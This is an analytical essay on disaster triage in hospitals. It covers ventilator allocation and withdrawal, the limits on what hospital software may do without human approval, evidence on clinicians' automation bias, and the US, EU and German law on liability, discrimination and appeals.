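The moral argument for a lottery is that it gives everyone who needs a ventilator an equal chance. A lottery is also practical because it needs no blood tests, so missing data can't distort it. People can't improve their odds by living near a hospital or getting better information. The case for a lottery is stronger if New York's bands predict death barely better than chance, because the bands would then work almost like a lottery while adding paperwork and possible bias.

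A pure lottery ignores real differences in patients' chances of survival. In the study by Walsh and colleagues, patients who started as red were nearly twice as likely to survive as those who started as blue. A lottery would give both groups the same chance of a ventilator, so more people would die.

One supporter of saving the most lives, speaking in a debate reported in CHEST Physician's *Debate weighs use of physiologic scoring systems in crisis standards of care*, argued that "some evidence is better than no evidence", especially when hospitals need public trust. Surveys cited by Gershengorn and colleagues suggest that the public also wants to save the most lives. But Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to prefer first come, first served, and less likely to want to save the most life-years. These differences matter because people won't have much trust in a rule they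 expect to work against them.

The argument for scores also depends on whether the rule identifies patients who are less likely to survive. Of the patients who would have lost ventilators under New York's original guideline, 44.4% would have survived, compared with about 41% of all patients in the crisis. On that rough comparison, choosing patients at random would have done no worse. The revised guideline would have done much better, with a figure of 25.3%. The best case is therefore for using scores only to separate patients with clearly different chances, and drawing lots among the rest.

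Withdrawing a ventilator is the hardest step to defend. The patient loses a treatment that may be working, and the staff who have cared for that patient for days have to remove it. Walsh and colleagues think a good triage committee might notice things that a score leaves out, but they worry about staffing one in an overstretched hospital.

The case for withdrawal is that one patient can occupy a ventilator that would have saved several others. Whether withdrawal saves lives depends on how long each patient needs the machine as well as on their chance of survival. Suppose new patients have a 35% chance and need a ventilator for 12 days each. A patient with a 20% chance who needs another 24 days is using a machine that could treat two of them in turn, saving 0.7 lives on average instead of 0.2. But a patient with a 60% chance who needs only 5 more days should keep it. Under New York's guideline,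 either patient can lose the ventilator, because the decision is based on the current score and its trend, without any estimate of how much longer the patient will need the machine.

Oregon's *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm* (2022) is more protective of patients who already have a scarce treatment, letting them keep it if they aren't getting worse. Under this rule, the patient whose score stayed at 6 would keep the ventilator, and so would most of the people who had been on one for a week without improving, the group in which 60.6% survived. But some new patients with better chances would have no ventilator available.

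## Deciding what software may do without approval

A hospital has to decide, action by action, what its software may do without approval in a disaster. Almost everyone would require approval for withdrawing a ventilator but not for sending every text message, and most of the changes that hospitals make in a disaster fall somewhere between the two.

### Four questions about an action

A hospital can sort actions by asking:

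1. How much harm does waiting do?
2. How bad is an error?
3. Can staff undo it?
4. Has someone with the power to authorise it done so?

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance on software that acts for people, bases risk assessment on how much the software can do, how freely it decides and whether staff can reverse its actions. It recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. In a disaster, the harm from waiting for approval matters just as much as these factors.

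Whether software may act without approval depends on the patient as well as the action. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* gives the example of booking a follow-up visit, which is usually low risk but becomes riskier if the patient's blood pressure has recently been low.

A hospital should classify an action by its effect on patients, whichever department runs the software, because departmental labels can mislead. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* puts "administrative and operational" software in its lowest risk tier, on the grounds that errors there have little direct effect on patients. But decisions about beds can also set priorities among patients.

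### Eight actions

| Action | Harm from waiting | Harm from an error | Undoing it | Who can authorise it | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert managers and page off-duty staff | High in a sudden disaster | Low | Easy | The hospital, in its disaster plan | Act alone |
| Hold an empty bed for an incoming patient | Moderate | Low | Easy | The bed manager, in advance | Act alone, with an expiry time |
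| Remove preselected fluids from order sets | Low for a day or two | Moderate | Easy | The pharmacy committee | Act alone once the committee has approved the exact change |
| Send ambulances with stable patients to another hospital | High | Moderate | Only for later journeys | The ambulance service | Act unless a dispatcher objects, within limits |
| Move a nurse to another ward | Moderate | Moderate to high | Easy after the shift | The nursing supervisor | Recommend |
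| Postpone a planned operation | Usually low | High for some patients | Partly | The surgeon and a senior manager | Recommend |
| Treat delayed patients before immediate ones | High | Very high | Impossible for anyone who dies waiting | The doctor in charge of the incident | Recommend |
| Withdraw a ventilator | High for the patient without one | Death | Usually impossible | A triage committee, under a published policy | Display information |

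A false alert makes some staff travel unnecessarily, while a late one can mean losing the first hour of the response. The main danger is that people start to ignore alerts after too many false ones, so the hospital should count the false alerts.

Holding a bed is almost as safe. If the patient never comes, the bed stays empty for a while, so the hold should expire after perhaps 30 minutes unless someone confirms the transfer.

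The fluid change affects many patients at once, but each still has a doctor who can order fluids. Months before any shortage, the committee can approve the wording, the exceptions and the stock level that triggers the change, so the software carries out a decision people have already made.

Of these actions, redirecting ambulances is the hardest to classify as needing approval or not. Asking a dispatcher to approve each journey would keep crews waiting, and New York's rule already changes the default destination for whole neighbourhoods. But a patient taken to the wrong hospital is hard to transfer. The software should therefore exclude critical patients, as New York's rule does, and keep journeys under a maximum length.

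Varghese warns that even a nurse trained for one intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another without orientation or supervision. With one phone call, a supervisor can check whether the nurse is ready and give them a chance to refuse.

A planned operation is usually several hours away, so there is time to ask the surgeon, who may know that this particular tumour can't wait.

Changing the treatment order is urgent, but one decision covers every patient still in the queue. If the doctor in charge spends two minutes on it and 50 people are waiting, the review takes less than three seconds per patient. Approving a rule takes much less time than approving each action that follows from it.

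For ventilators, the software can calculate scores and point out missing tests. It shouldn't name which patient should lose a ventilator, because the committee would then start from the software's answer.

### When approval is worth its delay

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected losses from each one's missed failures and false alarms. The same reasoning gives a simple test for whether software should need approval to act.

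Let p be the chance that an action is right, w the harm if it is wrong, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and d the harm of waiting for the review. Review prevents (1 − p) × c × w of harm on average. Waiting does harm only when the action is right, since nobody suffers from a delay to a mistake, so its average cost is p × d. Approval is worth its delay when:

(1 − p) × c × w > p × d

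Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer catches half of its errors, and delaying a correct action does 1 unit of harm. If an error does 10 units of harm, requiring approval prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 units per decision but causes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units through delay, so it does more harm than good. If an error does 100 units, approval prevents 5 units and still causes only 0.9. The two effects are equal when an error is 18 times as harmful as the delay.

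The break-even point rises with the software's accuracy. At 99% accuracy, requiring approval is worthwhile only if an error is more than 198 times as harmful as the wait. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly suggests relaxing approval requirements for software that has proven reliable. But if a disaster brings unfamiliar patients and accuracy falls to 70%, the break-even point drops to about 5. Software that was reliable enough to act without approval on ordinary days may therefore need supervision during a disaster, when supervisors are busiest.

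*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the harm from an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it, and adds that errors spread when later actions build on earlier mistakes. With its illustrative numbers, people should review about a fifth of actions if the harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them if the harm is 80% of that cost. Spreading errors matter in hospitals because a wrong bed count can lead to a wrong transfer, which can leave an ambulance unavailable where it is needed. However, the formula assigns no harm to reviewed actions, so it in effect assumes that reviewers catch every error.

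### How many errors clinicians catch

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Several recent experiments measured this bias by giving clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians recruited online each judged 21 written cases, in which the AI was right 10 times and wrong 11 times. They accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. On average they rated the wrong advice as less trustworthy than the correct advice, so some apparently accepted advice they doubted.

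Intensive care doctors did much better in a mock ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, showed 38 doctors six patients each, with safe advice on drug and fluid doses for four and unsafe advice for two. The doctors said whether they would stop each dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, and they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones. But the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody was in a hurry, so 83% is probably a best case. Eye-tracking also showed no sign that the doctors went back to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, which is a concern for bed planning because a bad plan may look ordinary until someone checks it against the ward.

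The lowest figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

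The table uses these results as rough values of c in the approval test, with p = 0.9 and d = 1.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice resisted | Harm of an error at which approval starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 45 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 20 |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | 50% | 18 |
| Intensive care doctors, extreme doses | 83% | 11 |

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When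 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, which is more time than doctors can expect in a disaster.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because people moved further towards the AI's number. A hospital manager who has two minutes to judge a forecast of 40 extra patients could likewise move too far towards the software's number.

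*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 32 observations (0.6%) and improved in more. That figure covers all the AI-assisted observations, including those where the advice was correct, so it doesn't measure how often users caught wrong advice. It does suggest that automation bias causes little harm when the software is rarely wrong.

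Design can help too:

- Warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Three other language models supplied the ratings, which would help less if all the models made the same mistake.
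- Easy rejection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort. If accepting a bed move takes one click, rejecting it shouldn't require a written explanation.
- Judging first. Clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports. Asking for the reviewer's own answer first should raise c, but it also raises d.

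Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may not be enough to get its errors corrected. In the experiment with 2,784 people, those who liked AI corrected it less, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, wrong AI classifications swayed most physicians whatever they thought of AI.

These experiments were about diagnosis and treatment, so they are only a rough guide to how well a bed manager would do.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

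Even a careful reviewer can check only a limited number of recommendations an hour. Suppose the software produces 60 an hour and two reviewers take five minutes over each. Together they can check 24 an hour, leaving 36 unchecked. After three hours, 108 recommendations are waiting, and clearing them would take another four and a half hours even if no more arrived, by which time most would be out of date.

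To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend two minutes on each recommendation instead of five. The screen would show 60 human approvals an hour. But if rushing cut the share of errors caught from 50% to 20%, the break-even point would rise from 18 to 45. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that frequent or rushed requests make reviews worse.

Choosing which recommendations people review can prevent more harm than reviewing them in order of arrival. Suppose 10 of the 60 recommendations could each do 100 units of harm if wrong, and the other 50 could each do 10. If the software is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, each review prevents an average of 5 units of harm for a high-harm action and 0.5 for a low-harm one. Checking 24 in order of arrival would cover about 4 high-harm and 20 low-harm actions, preventing about 30 units. Checking only the 10 high-harm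 actions would prevent 50 units and take 50 of the 120 available reviewer-minutes. The low-harm actions fail the approval test anyway, so the software can carry them out within set limits if someone has authorised it to.

The hospital also needs to notice when approval has become a formality. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the software and how quickly they respond. A manager who approves 40 transfers in a row, each within four seconds, isn't reviewing them. A low override rate alone is harder to interpret, because it could also mean the software's recommendations are good.

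### What the test leaves out

Reviewers also block good recommendations. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, a figure that may be slightly too high because the researchers counted missing answers as rejections. The doctors in the mock ward stopped 29% of the safe doses. If r is the share of right actions that a reviewer rejects and b is the harm of never taking them, the cost of approval becomes:

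p × [(1 − r) × d + r × b]

With r = 0.165 and b = 30, this comes to 5.2 units instead of 0.9. Approval would then narrowly fail the test even for an error causing 100 units of harm.

The test also treats errors as separate events, but one wrong setting can produce the same mistake for every patient in the building, and a reviewer who accepts it once will probably accept it again. So the hospital should estimate w for the whole run of actions that could go wrong before anyone notices.

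More fundamentally, p has a clear meaning only if people agree on what is right. Software could follow New York's ventilator guideline perfectly and still do what supporters of White and Lo's rule would call wrong.

The formula also leaves out consent and legitimacy. A patient may refuse a transfer that would improve their chances, and the refusal counts even if the software predicted the benefit correctly. With a high enough p, the formula would also let software withdraw ventilators by itself. If the software were right 99.9% of the time and a wrong withdrawal did 1,000 units of harm, approval would prevent 0.5 units and cause about 1. But the patient's family could still ask who decided, and telling them that the expected harm was lower wouldn't answer that. Someone must have the authority to make the decision and be available to explain it. The fourth question is therefore separate from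 the arithmetic, because a score can be a reason to refuse permission but can't authorise an action. The law may also require human oversight regardless of the test's result.

### Forms of approval and override

If a committee approves actions in advance, the software can take them during a disaster without waiting for approval. This works when people can describe both the situation and the response precisely, as in the National Academies' example of a fire on a ward. The committee can't foresee everything, so the software also needs a clear rule for handing unfamiliar cases back to a person.

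With a veto period, the software acts unless someone objects in time. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a simulation of a nuclear power plant emergency procedure that compared this design with requiring prior approval and with acting first and telling the operator afterwards. The procedure finished fastest with the veto period, but the operator's mental load was lowest when the software acted first.

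A veto protects patients only if someone reviews the software's recommendations. In the overload example, reviewers look at 40% of them, so if they catch half the errors they see, they stop only 20% of all errors. A hospital should therefore use a veto period only for actions it could accept without any review.

Some fighter aircraft let software take a much more drastic step unless the pilot vetoes it. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. Silence suggests that the pilot can't act, and the aircraft will crash if the computer does nothing. A hospital manager who doesn't respond is more often busy with something else, such as a phone call.

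Two-person approval catches more errors than one-person approval, but fewer than it would if the reviewers made mistakes independently. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors would together catch 75%, but in practice they look at the same screen and may be misled in the same way. In the study by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses themselves, and the share rose to 92% when doses they referred to a senior colleague were included. Two independent reviewers who each caught 83% would have caught 97%, and the 92% assumes that the senior colleague would always have rejected the dose. A second person can also make things worse, as when the actor playing the nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had meant to stop.

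The second reviewer also takes up scarce time and blocks more good actions. If two people each independently reject 16.5% of correct recommendations and either can say no, together they block about 30% of them. Requiring both approvals is reasonable for a rare, irreversible decision but wasteful for bed moves.

Restricting the size and speed of automatic changes limits the harm from errors before anyone notices them. If software may redirect at most five patients an hour and staff need two hours to notice a fault, the software can misdirect no more than ten patients. Limits should also prevent rapid reversals, which can happen when crisis rules switch on and off at a single threshold. Inagaki cites an experiment in which control of a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles made performance worse. A minimum time between changes would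 prevent rapid reversals, but people should be able to override it.

Automatic expiry suits changes that stay in effect, such as a new ambulance map or a restriction on fluids, but it can't reverse a discharge once the patient has gone home.

A stop control should prevent new actions but leave confirmed bed reservations in place, so that patients already in ambulances don't lose their beds. The person in charge of the ward or the incident should be able to use it without asking the software team.

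The software should also give way when staff act against it without pressing an override button. Inagaki recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, in which the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing and then tried to land by hand. The autopilot treated the pilot's inputs as a disturbance and countered them with more force. A milder version of this can happen with a bed program. If a nurse keeps a bed empty for a reason not recorded in the program, it may reassign the bed every few minutes. One manual change should suspend the program's control of that bed until a person restores it.

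### When waiting for approval costs lives

The best argument against requiring approval is that slow decisions also kill people. In Washington State, a few critically ill patients died before anyone could move them. If software is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, approval stops 5 mistakes in every 100 actions and delays 90 good decisions. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that people have the least attention to spare for supervising an aid when they most need its help.

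Inagaki's analysis of aircraft take-offs puts the argument in mathematical form. When an engine-failure alert comes on, the pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop. The alert may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. By comparing the expected losses, Inagaki proved that the pilot should decide while the aircraft is well below the speed at which it can no longer safely stop. Close to that speed, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide. Clearer displays helped pilots, but in experiments their decisions were still less accurate than when the computer could take over.

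This is a good reason to let software send alerts and hold beds by itself. It is a weaker reason to automate most other hospital decisions, where staff have minutes or hours to decide. A hospital moving patients after an earthquake also has many options and poor data, while a pilot in this situation has only two options and a decision speed worked out beforehand.

Hospitals can also keep the approval step and avoid much of the delay by having the software prepare for a transfer while a doctor considers it. The software can hold the bed, call the ambulance and prepare the notes. If the ambulance takes 40 minutes to arrive and the doctor takes five to decide, approval doesn't delay the patient. An ambulance will occasionally make a wasted trip, which matters if there are only two.

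Ventilators are the hardest case, because a patient who can't breathe has only minutes to live. Staff can keep the patient breathing with a hand-operated bag, but that takes one staff member per patient, so it might give a committee an hour to decide, but not a day. If many patients arrive together, some may die while the committee meets.

But faster withdrawal saves lives only if the rule directs ventilators to the right patients. In the simulation of New York's original guideline, patients who received reallocated ventilators were no more likely to survive than those who went without. Carrying out that rule instantly would probably not have saved more people than leaving the ventilators with the patients who already had them.

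## Legal responsibility, records and appeals

Even if a hospital limits its software carefully, some decisions will harm patients, and families will want to know who is responsible. In a hypothetical case, an earthquake fills an American hospital and the governor declares a state of emergency. A 58-year-old woman is in the emergency department with pneumonia. The hospital's bed program lists her as stable enough to move to a smaller hospital two hours away, partly because one of her blood tests is missing and the program counts missing results as normal. The charge nurse, who has two minutes for each recommendation, accepts it. The woman gets much worse in the ambulance and dies.

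### Who answers for the transfer

American law would treat the people and organisations involved very differently:

- The nurse. Malpractice law compares a clinician with a reasonable colleague in the same circumstances. An earthquake is part of the circumstances, but a recommendation on a screen is no defence by itself.
- The incident commander, who decided that two minutes was enough. Commanders are usually hospital employees, so the family would normally sue the hospital.
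- The hospital. It generally answers for its employees' negligence, and also for its own, such as buying the program without checking how it handles missing data.
- The state. Declaring an emergency is a policy decision, and states are immune from most lawsuits over those.
- The vendor, which wrote the faulty rule. The family could claim negligence or a defective product, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The hospital's contract may also make it cover the vendor's losses.

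Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the hospital. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) describes a "duty to plan" for mass casualties, citing a lawsuit over Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where patients died after Hurricane Katrina. The parties settled in March 2011, so the case set no precedent, but it shows that families can sue over a hospital's preparations as well as its bedside care.

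The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 adds a stricter duty to stabilise emergency patients before transferring them, unless the patient asks to go or a doctor certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. The hospital would have to argue that the woman was stable, and part of its evidence would come from a program that treated a missing test as a good result.

### What an emergency declaration changes

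States decide when to adopt crisis standards of care, and they do so in different ways. No federal official declares them for the whole country. In September 2021 Idaho's health department activated them in the north of the state and then statewide. The California Department of Public Health's *California SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic Crisis Care Guidelines* (2020) leave more to hospitals. They set conditions for rationing, including a declared emergency, no remaining surge capacity in the region and no possibility of transferring patients or bringing in supplies in time. But each hospital chooses its own process, and the guidelines expressly preserve its responsibilities, so it can't shift blame to the state by following them.

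This is awkward for hospital groups that use one software program in several states. The Institute of Medicine warns that detailed policies set at corporate headquarters can conflict with efforts to keep care consistent within a region. A rule that headquarters sends to every site overnight could cause the same conflict, so the software needs to track which authority has activated which rules, where, and until when.

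Under section 1135 of the Social Security Act, the health secretary can suspend penalties for transferring unstable patients, but only if the President and the secretary have each declared an emergency. A governor's declaration isn't enough. Except in a pandemic, this waiver generally lasts 72 hours from when the hospital activates its disaster plan. If an automated bed program still uses looser transfer rules on the fourth day, the hospital is no longer protected from those penalties. The waiver also doesn't prevent a patient's family from suing for malpractice.

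Protection from such lawsuits comes mostly from state law, which can change quickly. In April 2020 New York protected hospitals and their staff from most claims about care during the pandemic. The law made an exception for gross negligence, but decisions resulting from a shortage of resources or staff didn't count as gross negligence. The state repealed the law a year later.

The federal PREP Act of 2005 gives stronger protection in fewer situations. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people who make, distribute or use the drugs, vaccines and devices it lists are immune from most lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. During Covid-19 the health department took the view that this immunity could cover withholding a scarce item from one person to give it to another. A ventilator decision might therefore qualify, but the woman's transfer almost certainly wouldn't, because it didn't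 involve a listed product.

### Disability and discrimination

Emergency declarations don't suspend civil rights laws. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. A May 2024 rule applies it to medical treatment, including decisions to allocate or withdraw scarce resources. A hospital may not deny treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will be a burden, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It may still refuse treatment for a legitimate medical reason. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, a 2026 proposal from the federal health department (HHS), would revise a different paragraph of the rule, on gender identity.

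Software can break this rule without containing any field for disability. The brain part of the SOFA score depends on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 5 points for speech. Suppose a patient with cerebral palsy is fully alert but has never been able to form words, and gets 2 points for speech. Their coma scale total is 12 instead of 15, which adds 2 points to the SOFA score. If the other organs score 6, the patient's SOFA score is 8 instead of 6, and they drop from red to yellow under New York's ventilator guideline. The hospital should compare the patient with their own usual condition, so the software needs a way to record that condition.

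Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers more kinds of discrimination: race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Section 92.210 of its implementing rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers "patient care decision support tools", which include printed flowcharts as well as software, so a hospital can't avoid the rule by going back to paper. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the rule as requiring hospitals to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools. Specifically, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

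This part of the rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down some of the rule's provisions in Tennessee v. Kennedy, but the others remain in effect, according to the HHS notice (2026). The ruling concerned gender identity (HHS press release, 2026).

A hospital could finish the required search for risky inputs without noticing that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk of death, because race is not an input to the score. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but someone has to compare predictions with outcomes to discover the problem. Scores that include age carry a more obvious legal risk. Federal law allows some uses of age, but California's guidelines rule out allocating care on the basis of age, disability, expected quality of life, ability to pay, immigration status and many other characteristics.

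### What the device regulator leaves out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but it probably has no authority over the bed program. In 2016 Congress excluded administrative software, including software for managing admissions and inventory, from the definition of a device.

Congress also excluded some software that recommends treatment. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that displays a SOFA score with its six parts might qualify. One that gives only an unexplained risk of death probably wouldn't, nor would one that changed treatment by itself. The FDA reasoned in 2022 guidance that clinicians making urgent decisions may have no time for independent review. It relaxed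 parts of that guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review still applies because it is in the statute.

The boundary depends too much on what a vendor calls its product. The woman's transfer changed her treatment as much as a drug order would have, even though "admissions management" sounds harmless. A hospital shouldn't assume that a federal agency has checked such a program for safety.

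### The European Union's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, names some of these uses directly. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It is less clear whether the list includes a program that chooses which hospital an ambulance drives to, or one that moves inpatients.

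Vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias as something overseers must be able to watch for. A hospital using the system has duties too:

- It must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system.
- It must keep the logs for at least six months.
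- It must tell patients when the system helps make decisions about them.
- If it is a public hospital or provides a public service, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

Patients can also demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

None of these duties applies yet. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, lists the Act as in force, but an amendment has postponed its high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*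 (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment also gives hospitals a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, where this is strictly necessary.

Even after 2027, the Act will not cover some important software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The definition would include a risk score learned from hospital records but probably not New York's ventilator guideline written in ordinary code, though either could leave a patient without a ventilator.

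Two other EU laws fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital where staff accept nearly every recommendation. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive covers only products sold from that date on.

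### Germany's missing triage law

Germany had a federal law on rationing intensive care until its Constitutional Court struck it down. In 2021 the court had ruled that lawmakers must protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not age, disability or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law prohibited withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another.

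That last rule would have prohibited most of the rationing in the simulation of New York's guideline. But section 5c applied only when an infectious disease contributed to the shortage, so it would not have covered a shortage caused by a fire like the one in Crans-Montana.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court ruled in their favour on 23 September 2025. The official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void because it is incompatible with the freedom to practise an occupation. The court found that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a law, because that power belongs to the 16 states. It didn't decide whether the section's content was acceptable, so the ruling doesn't endorse taking ventilators away from patients. The duty to protect disabled people also remains. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for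 constitutional lawyers, complained that the court had told the federal legislature to act and then ruled four years later that it had no power to do so.

No replacement was in place by autumn 2026. In June the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that a law is needed to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it themselves, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *GKM-Vorsitzender fordert schnelles Krisengesetz vom Bund* (2026) reports that the federal health minister had promised a general law on crisis preparedness in health care but had not presented it by 1 October.

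The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling leaves German doctors with more freedom but less protection. *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (Heuking, 2025) points out that Section 5c no longer binds them. Ordinary criminal law still applies, however. In 2020 the German Ethics Council advised that ending one patient's treatment to save another is not objectively lawful, although a doctor who did so conscientiously might expect leniency. A German hospital would therefore take a serious legal risk by installing software that recommends withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another.

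### A named owner and a usable record

Whatever the law, nobody can work out who was responsible for the woman's transfer without knowing what happened. The hospital should start by naming an owner for each rule, meaning an individual (not "the digital team") who approved it, can explain it and has the power to withdraw it. In this case, the owner would have to explain why the program counted a missing blood test as normal.

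The software should then record every decision automatically, because staff in a disaster won't have time to fill in forms. The table shows what such a record might contain for the woman's transfer.

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Oxygen level from 18:50; one blood test missing | Some data were more than two hours old |
| Rule version | Transfer rule 3.2, with its owner's name and approval date | Who approved the treatment of missing data |
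| Recommendation | 21:14, transfer; second on a list of 14 patients | Which other patients the program considered |
| Display | Score shown; missing test not shown | The nurse couldn't see the problem |
| Action | Nurse accepts at 21:16; ambulance leaves at 22:05 | There were 49 minutes in which to stop the transfer |
| Overrides | None here; 3 of 41 recommendations rejected that shift | Whether staff ever said no |
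| Workload | 36 recommendations waiting | Why the review took two minutes |

Without the display and workload entries, the record would show only that a nurse approved a fatal transfer. The rule version matters because a vendor may have corrected the program by the time anyone investigates. The hospital should keep the old version in a form it can rerun on the same inputs.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because families often have two or three years to sue and may need months just to discover that software was involved.

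Hospitals may worry about keeping detailed records because, in some cases, the records will help people sue them. But the records can also protect staff who acted reasonably, and without them the hospital can't find other patients harmed by the same fault.

### Notice and appeal

When a hospital transfers a patient because it is full, staff should tell the family the reason before the patient leaves. They should also say that software suggested the transfer, who approved it, and whom to call to object. This takes a minute or two. If the patient dies after the move, an explanation months later can help the family understand the death, but it comes too late for them to object. Existing rights of access mostly provide information after the transfer. American privacy law entitles patients to copies of the records used to make decisions about them, but the hospital normally has 30 days to provide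 them.

Some decisions need faster appeals than others. The family had 49 minutes to appeal the transfer before the ambulance left. In that time, a doctor who hadn't approved the move could have looked at the chart, noticed the missing test and ordered it. For a postponed operation, an answer the next day is usually soon enough. A patient's own doctor can override a fluid restriction at once, so a separate appeal would add little.

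Hospitals need separate appeals processes for allocating ventilators and for withdrawing them. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy limits appeals against a first allocation to errors in applying the rule, such as a miscalculated score, which staff can check quickly. Appeals against withdrawal can raise other grounds, and at least three people from outside the triage team and the patient's care team decide them by majority vote.

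Such a committee could probably keep up with appeals. In the simulation of New York's guideline, about 154 patients lost a ventilator over 15 days, or roughly ten a day across the hospital group. If every family appealed and each hearing took half an hour, hearings would take about five hours a day. On the worst days, the committee would need a second panel. The patient should keep the ventilator until the committee decides, but another patient may have to rely on a hand-operated bag while waiting, which is a reason to set a strict time limit on hearings.

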